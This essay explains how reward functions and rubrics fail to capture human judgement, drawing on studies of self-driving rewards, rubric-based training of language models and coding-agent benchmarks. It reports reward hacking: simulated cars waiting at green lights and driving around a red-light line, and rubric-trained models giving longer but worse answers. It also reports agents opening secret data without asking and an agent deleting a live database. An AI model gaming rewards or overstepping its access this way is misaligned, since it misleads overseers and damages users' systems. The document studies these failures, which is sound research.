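The shaping terms are mostly rules of thumb, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. They make learning easier because the program gets feedback long before it reaches a destination. But a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car changes lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the penalty doesn't include the reason for it, so the program has no basis for making exceptions.

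Outcomes are hard to write down too. Knox and colleagues tried scoring progress as the share of the route completed. Under that formula, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service for their own commutes. Most people would agree, but might not think of this case until they saw the formula. Comfort is also hard to specify. A car that brakes late may be safe and still frighten a passenger who briefly wonders whether it will brake at all.

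### How many kilometres per crash?

To test whether a reward function ranks drives in the right order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine functions they could test gave the crash a higher score, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where this matters less. The function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress and took away 0.00002 points for a crash with total damage, which is what the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It also took away two points for leaving the lane, but a crash halfway along a 1 km route still scored 501, against 0 for staying parked.

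If a function does rank parking above crashing, we can ask what crash rate it would accept. Suppose a trip is 10 km long, and the car gets 1 point per kilometre and loses 50 for a collision. A successful trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45, and staying parked scores 0. If a share *p* of trips succeed, driving and parking have the same average score when

10*p* − 45(1 − *p*) = 0.

This gives *p* = 45/55, or about 0.82, which is 4.5 successful trips for every crash. The car covers 45 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the failed one, so driving and parking score the same at one crash per 50 km. If the car crashes less often, driving scores higher.

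In this simple case, driving breaks even when the points collected between crashes equal the penalty for a crash. With a penalty of 50 points and a reward of 1 point per kilometre, that means one crash every 50 km.

If the designer also takes away 5 points for staying parked, the right-hand side of the equation becomes −5 and the break-even distance falls to about 32 km. A designer might add this penalty just to get the car moving, without noticing that it also makes crashes more acceptable.

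Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the two functions that had ranked parking above crashing. One was for crossing junctions with a blocked view. A successful crossing scored 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time ran out −1, so *p* was 0.83. Each crossing was only about 20 metres long, which means the function broke even at one crash per 110 metres. The other function, for driving through crowds, broke even at 1.02 km. (The appendix lists a crash score of −515.71 for this function, which leaves out the car's speed. The 1.02 km matches the correct score of about −2,342.)

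They estimated how far American drivers travel between collisions reported to the police. A drunk driver aged 16 or 17 travels roughly 2,000 km per crash, and even the stricter function would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes over the same distance. They assumed that being drunk multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would travel about 75,000 km per crash. At 1 point per kilometre, a function would need a crash penalty of about 75,000 points to require that standard.

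The comparison is rough, because people don't report every bump to the police, but unreported bumps are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap. Designers do have a reason to use small penalties. A program that has just started learning crashes constantly, and with a penalty of 75,000 it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

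### Designing rewards by trial and error

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had written a reward function, trained a program with it, watched the result and adjusted the function until they were satisfied. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each and watched them do the same with a much simpler task. All had some training in reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students.

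Participants had to train an agent that moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is for it to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. They chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and the reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

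One correct answer was to give the agent 1 point whenever it was not hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from this. But 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties, and 16 of the 30 (53%) submitted a function whose highest-scoring behaviour was not the best way to do the task.

The main cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed, which 83% of them did at some point. For example, one participant chose these rewards:

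| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This ranking is sensible, since the agent has to deal with thirst before it can eat. But the program adds up the rewards over all the steps. The agent can stand by the water and collect 0.3 points most of the time, whereas on the way to the food it risks becoming thirsty and losing a point per step. The best strategy under this function is to keep drinking and never eat.

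Similarly, the pathologists named useful signs for the soybean rules, but the scoring formula combined them badly. Only about 30% of Booth's participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant warned against giving points for being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 points for it. That function failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues also checked whether people had overfitted their reward functions to one learning algorithm. They trained agents on each participant's functions, using standard versions of three algorithms, and counted the submitted function as overfitted if an earlier one did clearly better with any of the three. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 (68%) had submitted an overfitted function. One participant had tried a function that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms, then submitted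 one that scored 1,031.

The 68% figure depends on a low threshold. A difference of 20,000 points over 5,000 rounds counted as clearly better, but that is only four more steps without hunger per 200-step round. A separate computer experiment is stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned from them, then ranked them again after changing how much weight the learning algorithm gave to future rewards. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). So a function that worked well in one project may work badly in another, even if the task is the same.

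### Treating the written reward as evidence

Of the 16 participants whose functions failed, 11 had written functions that worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. They may have had only the easier layouts in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot allow for this by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer was thinking about, rather than as a complete definition of what is good.

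Their assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour the designer really wants in the training environment. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w\*·φ̃).

Here w̃ is the written reward, w\* is the true one, and M̃ is the training environment. Both rewards are lists of weights, such as the points for each type of ground. The list φ̃ describes what the robot does in training if it follows the written reward, such as how many squares of each type it crosses. The true value of that behaviour is w\*·φ̃, which multiplies each count by its true weight and adds up the results. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

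The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to the true reward:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β × w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*).

P(w\*) is the robot's prior probability that w\* is the true reward. Z(w\*) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so that the probabilities of those rewards add up to 1.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on a map with two routes, one across six squares of dirt and the other across four squares of grass. She writes a reward of −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route. She doesn't think of lava, so it gets 0. At first, the robot considers three possible true rewards equally likely. To keep the calculation short, suppose also that β is 1 and that the designer could have written only two rewards, one leading to each route.

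| Possible true reward | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | 0 | −6 | −12 | 47% |
| B | −1 | −3 | −20 | −6 | −12 | 47% |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −4 | 6% |

Reward C becomes unlikely, because a designer who wanted it would probably have written a reward that sent the robot across the grass. But A and B lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the reward she wrote is no evidence for one over the other.

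The robot then reaches a place where it can cross either two squares of lava or six of dirt. If it follows the written reward literally, it takes the shortcut, because lava carries no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst case. The shortcut could be worth −40 under B, while the dirt route is worth −6 under all three, so the robot stays on the dirt.

In their simulations, robots using this method went onto lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. In a harder version, the designer had no lava detector and the robot had only 50 sensor readings to go by. The method still helped, though it did worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted all ground into the familiar types. The designers were simulated, so the results don't show how well the method would handle the mistakes real people make. For instance, a program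 built on the assumption that Booth's participants were good at writing rewards would have misinterpreted the rewards written by those who forgot that rewards add up.

The method also makes a robot avoid anything new, including things the designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. A car meets something slightly unfamiliar on most trips, so it couldn't ask every time. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features specified in advance, so somebody has to decide what is worth measuring, as with the soybeans.

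### How driving systems are trained and scored now

In 2025 and 2026, developers typically first train a driving model on recorded driving and then improve it with reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the rewards can come from hand-written rules, trained models that judge driving, or other checks. Hand-written reward terms are still common in published research.

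Many researchers use the PDM Score, which comes from a driving benchmark called NAVSIM, both to train models and to compare them. *DriveReward* (2026) gives the formula as

score = no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each part is at most 1. The first two parts multiply the rest, so a car that causes a crash scores 0, however far it gets. This improves on most of the functions Knox and colleagues studied, because a car parked on a clear road scores more than one that crashes: it gets 7/12, or 0.58, for its safety margin and comfort. But a perfect drive scores 1, so driving still scores higher on average than parking unless the chance of causing a crash in that scene is above 42%.

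Under these weights, an uncomfortable ride with full progress also scores the same as a comfortable one with 60% of the progress (10/12). Some passengers might agree with that trade-off, but the formula uses the same weights for someone late for a flight and someone who gets carsick.

Researchers still adjust such formulas by trial and error. *CARE-Drive* (2026) added an extra term for progress and tried different weights. The score was 88.74 without the term, 88.84 with a weight of 1, and slightly below 88.74 with a weight of 2. *DriveReward* tests combining the hand-written formula with a trained model's scores for obeying the law and following instructions.

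Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaRL* for reward functions with fewer terms. An older function rewarded a car at every moment for driving at the right speed, which at a red light is zero. Some cars learned to wait at green lights, because the light would soon turn red again and they could keep collecting points without risk. Jaeger and colleagues instead give points only for completing the route, 100 in total. Speeding and similar faults reduce the points, and a collision ends the drive and deducts 1 more point. Their car scored 64 on a CARLA test, compared with 22 for the older method, though a program of hand-written driving rules scored 73.

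This function fails Knox's test because a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while staying parked scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that a beginner would not lose points for starting to drive. The function still discourages crashing halfway, since the car loses the other 50 points. But if a car is stuck halfway and its only way forward is a risky manoeuvre, the function favours trying it unless the chance of an immediate crash is above 98%.

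It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving program by running many copies of it on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia. Each car got 0.25 points per waypoint, and waypoints were about five seconds apart. At 50 km/h that is about 3.6 points per kilometre, and the largest collision penalty at that speed was about 2.4 points, so by my shortcut calculation above, roughly 0.7 km of driving offsets a crash. Yet they modelled their rewards on those of an earlier system, Gigaflow, whose cars reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

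The two figures are compatible because the break-even point only shows how much crashing a reward function allows. If a car can drive safely without giving up much progress, avoiding crashes scores higher even when the penalty is small. Knox's test is therefore a poor guide to how often a trained car will crash in ordinary traffic, but a better one to what it might do when safety and progress conflict.

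Sisask and colleagues drew most of the weights at random for each simulated car, to produce a mixture of careful and reckless drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a similar scheme. Drawing weights at random only postpones the choice, since Sisask and colleagues still had to pick one set when they tested their cars. They used the maximum for nearly every term.

Their cars also exploited a loophole in the red-light penalty. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points for crossing it. Some cars drove around the line by using the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined. Any human driver would know that the line means they have to stop, but the reward function only penalized crossing it.

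Sisask and colleagues left out any penalty for failing to stop at stop signs because the Tartu map did not distinguish them from give-way signs, which are much more common there. In CARLA's towns, the cars often drove past stop signs without stopping. In 62% of the 117 cases they reviewed, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. The cars had learned to give way to others, but not to stop at an empty junction, as the law requires.

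Commercial systems rely more on trained models to judge driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that drives, a simulator, and a "Critic" that evaluates the driving. The driving model learns in the simulator from rewards and penalties. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic checks for problems with safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort. A separate system in the car still applies explicit limits by checking each planned path against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Neither post includes the reward formula or its weights, so outsiders can't run Knox's test from these posts.

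A car also has to behave as other drivers expect, and knowing how to do that is closer to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars trained only to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. It therefore adds a reward for driving like a human, supplied by a model trained on human driving.

Jaeger and colleagues had no human reference values for comfort that suited CARLA's simulated cars. They set wide limits on movements such as braking and turning, and acknowledged that a ride within those limits might still be uncomfortable. *REvolve* (2024) suggests a way to use judgements that people can't turn into numbers. A language model writes several reward functions, people compare the driving each one produces, and the model revises the functions that led to the driving they liked best.

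## Stories, proofs and code: how much of human judgement a rubric can hold

A reward function for driving can at least count kilometres and collisions, but a short story offers little to count. Readers still agree well enough to push some stories to the top of a forum and ignore others. Companies that train language models need a reward for this kind of work too, and they increasingly get it from a rubric, a set of written criteria that another model uses to grade the answers. In October 2026 a group based mainly at Stanford published a large study of how much of people's judgement these rubrics leave out.

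### From answer keys to rubrics

For several years, developers trained language models mainly with reward models. People compared pairs of answers, and the reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer. Nobody had to explain why an answer was better, but the comparisons were expensive, and it was hard to tell which qualities the reward model had learned to score highly.

Mathematics and programming allowed a cheaper method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer against a key, or runs the code against a set of tests, and the model earns a reward if it passes. (Whether the people who maintain the software would accept code that passes is another matter.)

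A medical question usually has no answer key. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in 2022, had a model judge answers by a fixed list of written principles. More recent methods give each question its own rubric, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not. A grading model decides yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is

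(weights of good things done + weights of bad things avoided) / sum of all the weights,

ignoring the minus signs.

Suppose a parent asks about a child with a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for the correct dose of paracetamol and 1 for mentioning fluids, with −3 for recommending antibiotics. An answer that leaves out the dose but gets everything else right scores (5 + 1 + 3) / 12 = 0.75. If the answer also makes a false claim about rashes, it still scores 0.75, because the rubric has no criterion about rashes.

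### Programs, written criteria and a trained model

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to find out how much of people's preferences the best possible criteria could predict. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had already made about them for their own purposes. The texts came from seven fields: mathematics, programming, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Some judgements came from gatekeepers, such as patent examiners, who accept or reject each text. Others came from editors and juries who pick the best of a pool, or from crowds who vote, cite or follow. The researchers turned this data into 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which academic papers would win a prize.

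The judgements are less varied than the total makes them sound. About 219 million of them are reactions to news outlets' tweets, and another 76 million are upvotes on jokes. Most of the tasks have fewer than 400,000 judgements each.

For each task, they built three models to predict which texts people had preferred:

- **Programs only.** These are checks that a computer can run without a language model, such as whether a code change breaks any tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
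- **Programs plus written criteria.** A language model also grades each text on criteria such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud.
- **The full model.** This is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, trained directly on the texts and the judgements. It can also use the scores on the written criteria.

The articulability gap is the full model's score minus the score of the programs and written criteria together. If it is above zero, the full model has learned something about people's preferences that the criteria miss. The verifiability gap is how much the score rises when the written criteria are added to the programs.

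The full model learns from people's decisions, like the soybean program, but it doesn't have to produce rules that anyone can read.

### Upvotes on stories

One task uses r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people write stories from prompts and readers vote on them. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a random story readers liked above a random one they didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The programs and written criteria together scored 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792.

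To compare them, we subtract the 0.5 that guessing would earn:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%.

So the stated criteria account for about 57% of what the full model could predict, and the articulability gap is the other 43%. These percentages don't describe readers' taste as a whole, because the full model still ranks about one pair in five wrong. Nobody knows how much of that error comes from luck, from individual taste, or from shared taste that the model failed to learn.

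### Results by field and by judge

Written criteria and programs together accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in programming, mathematics, journalism and law. In humour, fiction and peer review, they accounted for 61% to 85%. Individual tasks varied more, with gaps of up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in programming.

Programs alone did much worse, accounting for between 13% and 80%, depending on the task. On a mathematics forum, checks for correct formulas and machine-checkable proofs scored at most 0.55 at predicting which answer the questioner would accept, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument with no jumps scored about 0.65. People who ask for help presumably want an explanation they can follow, which a correct proof may not give them.

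Stated criteria accounted for about 85% of the predictable preference in upvotes on jokes, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. But one of the strongest criteria was how likely the joke was to go viral. To apply it, a grader must already know a great deal about jokes and people. A language model has learned much of this from reading, but a program like MYCIN could not have used the criterion. In this study, a preference can therefore count as articulable even if the grader has to supply most of the judgement.

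The share also depended on who was judging:

| Judgement | Who makes it | Share that stated criteria account for |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of lists of stories | editors and other curators | all of it |
| Upvotes on stories | forum readers | 57% |
| Prizes for academic papers | juries | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | reviewers and editors | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | other researchers | 58% |

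Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement (a correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues consider this consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but acknowledge that their study does not test this directly.

Crowds may also be judging something other than quality. Citations reflect attention as well as merit, and the criteria that predicted citations agreed only moderately with those that predicted prizes. So a company that wants its model to write good stories may not want to predict upvotes.

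The result for best-of lists is also hard to interpret, because curators' choices were often the hardest for any of the models to predict. The criteria may have captured the curators' taste completely, or the full model may have failed to learn what the criteria missed.

### Trying to close the gap

A gap would also appear if the criteria were incomplete or badly worded, and the researchers spent much of the study trying to rule this out. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria. In one, a language model looked at texts that the current criteria had misjudged and suggested additional criteria. They also drew on a bank of 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and forum rules. For the story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the trend suggested a limit of about 0.668.

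To estimate what they had still missed, they adapted a method that ecologists use for counting species. If nearly every animal in the latest catch belongs to a known species, few unknown ones are likely to remain. For criteria, the estimate is

value still missing ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ),

where G is how much the last round of searching improved the score and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. With invented numbers, if the last round added 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria would add at most 0.004 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.001.

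This assumes that searches find the most useful criteria first. The researchers tested the assumption by cutting earlier searches short and comparing the estimate with what the rest of the search had found, and it held at all 30 points they tried. This result still can't rule out a valuable criterion that these methods would never propose. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might have thought of something the searches missed.

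They also reworded the criteria until this stopped helping, then estimated by extrapolation that an ideal grader would raise the score by at most 0.031 in any task. Other ways of combining the criteria made no difference.

The full model might also have relied on clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a story. The researchers searched for such clues, then removed them from the texts or corrected the scores for them. To test their checks, they planted false clues, including a footnote mark on 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and the checks found every planted clue.

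On the story upvotes, correcting for 70 such clues lowered the full model's score by 0.05, towards a limit of 0.73. The 57% figure was based on a score of 0.792, which matches the score before this correction. If we use the two limits instead, the stated criteria account for 73% (0.168 / 0.230), and the gap shrinks from 43% to 27%. That is small enough that a better grader might close a good part of it.

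### What the criteria missed

For each task, two people read 50 texts that scored highly under the full model but not under the criteria, and described what the texts had in common. They pointed to something in the text itself for 62% of the texts, most often clear writing or a twist, and to how the text compared with others for 22%, usually its novelty. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further.

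Clarity and surprise are ordinary rubric items. The grader probably lacked the skill to recognise them, and repeated rewording had not given it that skill.

The grader may have had trouble with novelty for a different reason. It saw only the story in front of it, while the full model had trained on thousands of other texts from the same source. A literary critic who had never visited the forum would have the same trouble, because they wouldn't know that its readers had seen the same twist twenty times that month. This is close to Collins's idea of knowledge that people acquire by taking part. Yet a small language model learned some of that knowledge from the record of votes, without taking part in the forum.

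The gap is what remained after Spangher and colleagues ruled out the other explanations they could test, and they do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. Its size depends on the models they used, because a better grader would shrink it and a better full model would widen it.

### Choosing by stated criteria

The gap affects which texts a model would choose. The researchers took groups of competing texts, such as all the answers to one question, and had each model select the best text in each group. For story upvotes, the full model chose a text that readers had favoured in about 6 more groups per hundred than the criteria-based model did. The difference was about 7 per hundred for accepted answers in mathematics and 17 for citations of papers. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks.

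They then collected 18 stories generated by language models for each prompt and added human ones. Nobody had voted on the generated stories, so they could only compare the full model's ranking with the criteria's. On average, the full model's top-ranked story was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked story was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's.

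For one prompt, about a necromancer, the story ranked first by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it had perfect marks for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite marks. Each story came about tenth out of 22 in the other ranking.

The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. They think choosing by the stated criteria loses the preferences nobody stated, while choosing by the full model keeps most of the stated ones. The evidence for this is thin. Both rankings could be wrong about what readers would like, and some of the difference follows from the design, because the full model could use the criteria's scores but the criteria could not use the full model's. The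 researchers left training a model against the criteria to future work.

### Training a model against a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had already done this for medical and scientific questions. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rubric scores as the reward. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained version.

With the rubric in front of them, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on seven-point scales:

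| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The reason may be that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones, like the unnoticed mistake about rashes in the fever answer.

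Having people write the rubrics may not solve this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, 76% of the weight was also for including things. A doctor can fairly quickly list what a good answer should contain, but the ways an answer can mislead are endless.

Grading mistakes caused a separate problem. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, marked some medical criteria as newly met when all three stronger models judged that they were not. The share of such criteria among those it marked as newly met rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The reversal from 85.8% to 78.4% happened with the better grader, so bad grading is unlikely to be the main cause.

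All the judges were language models, and each version of the experiment had only one training run. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations, in every run. Training raised the coverage score by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness score, which was not part of the reward, by 28. Judges from two model families, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model.

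One remedy is to extract some of the missing criteria from a signal of overall preference and add them to the rubric, as Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) do in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They report generally better answers than from training on the rubric or the preference signal alone. A precaution that takes less work would be to have people or models compare some of the answers without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and stop training when the answers start to do worse in those comparisons.

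### Choosing between research proposals

Some work has to be judged before it is done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. For each proposal, four of the researchers scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

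Before discussing them, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement between researchers from different pairs was 49%, so talking did not improve agreement in general. It seemed to help only when researchers were strongly confident in their judgement. In those cases, agreement rose from 59% to 68%.

Baig and colleagues also studied transcripts of the discussions to see why people disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix both. But 23% of disagreements were about what was likely to work, for instance how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% were about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. A rubric could set those weights, but people would still have to judge what is likely to work.

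The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had confidently scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference in 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it in 60%, and the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so 60% may be only slightly better than guessing, though it is probably below the researchers' rate.

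Most models did better with the researchers' rubric. Adding examples of the researchers' judgements helped only some models. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of what made a proposal good.

Part of the models' problem was failing to follow an instruction, which had little to do with taste. The rubric told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models still chose on that basis 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy.

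A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that nobody in the study had enough information. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models apparently couldn't search the web. The objection is reasonable, since a researcher who had to spend four months on a project would surely think about it for longer than ten minutes.

Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance here, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

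*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger comparison, also found that models did worse than people. Agents read the research in an area up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions people went on to work in than at turning them into the concrete approaches people chose. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI also thought the AI proposals were less likely to succeed. Proposals unlike any human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked.

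## Coding agents given incomplete instructions

People often leave out details when they tell an agent what to do, such as which server they mean. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it deleted the live database and its backups. The instruction had not restricted the agent to the test copy.

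In 2026, several research groups removed or blurred part of a complete request and checked whether the agent asked or guessed. These tests cover facts that someone had already written down. It is harder to test whether agents lack know-how that nobody has written down, and the closest evidence comes from studies that compare agents' work with the judgement of the software's maintainers.

### A report that looked right

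*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to write a report from a system's access logs. The agent needs the log format, some overall statistics and a count of web addresses. It can also open two items it does not need, a "retention profile" and a "security-debug packet", which contain internal data and secrets. In the complete version of the task, the list of tools identifies both items as private or secret. In an altered version, the access rules are ambiguous and the list presents both items as related to validation.

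Huang and colleagues gave the altered version to the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in a harness called Codex (a harness is the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its actions). In the first run, the agent opened both items, guessing that it needed them and was allowed to open them when it could have asked. It then finished the report, which was identical to the reports from runs that had left the items alone, so anyone who checked only the report would have thought that everything had gone well.

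In all three runs, the agent produced a complete report and broke the access rules. Huang and colleagues ran the task 24 times in total, with two models, two harnesses and both versions of the instructions, and the agent never asked a question. The ambiguity doesn't explain every violation, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also broke the rules in one of its three Codex runs with the complete instructions.

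The guess was understandable. Huang and colleagues print the exact wording of a similar task, in which the agent must find times for a meeting. Under the complete request, the agent may not open protected profiles, while under the ambiguous one it is barred only from clearly secret material and must "decide whether the task-adjacent readiness profile is needed". A new employee might well open the profile too, though a careful one would probably check first.

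### How often agents asked

Huang and colleagues made six altered versions of each of 48 tasks. Each version left the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The request becomes to pick a suitable summary of the file when the goal is ambiguous, and only names the file and some restrictions when the goal is missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, tried every version, including the original, three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task without breaking any of the original rules.

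| What the request lacked | Success | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | | |
| Clear goal | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Any goal | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Clear context | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Key context | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Clear rules | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Any relevant rules | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate. Whenever an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced the result with the same agent's average on the complete task. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. The replacement raised success in those runs by about 76 percentage points, and so raised overall success by about 24 points (0.318 × 76). The estimate is generous because it assumes that the answer supplies everything missing and ignores any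 rule the agent broke before asking.

The low success rates are less alarming than they look. An agent that stopped to ask for a missing goal did the right thing, but the run still counted as a failure. In the meeting task, the version with missing rules also told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that followed this instruction broke a rule it had never been told, so the 0% success rate is weak evidence of how careful the agents were.

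Agents asked questions most often when the request had no goal, a gap anyone would notice. They asked least often when a rule was missing, presumably because nothing in the request suggested that one existed. When the context was ambiguous, they processed about 69% more text than with the complete request, probably because they compared possible sources instead of asking which one to use.

How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Averaged over the altered tasks, they asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three.

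### Acting on the wrong thing

A wrong guess does more damage if the agent can delete things. Ji and colleagues built the UnderSpecBench benchmark from 69 kinds of routine operations work, such as deleting old code branches, restarting services and silencing alerts. They based each kind on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each kind of task, varying three things:

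- how clearly it stated the action (four levels);
- how precisely it identified the object, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates (four levels);
- whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread (two levels).

The computer environment and the one safe action stayed the same in all 32 versions, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. A program compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed something other than the intended object, an overly wide action if the agent did more than the task required, or both.

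| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Too wide | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |

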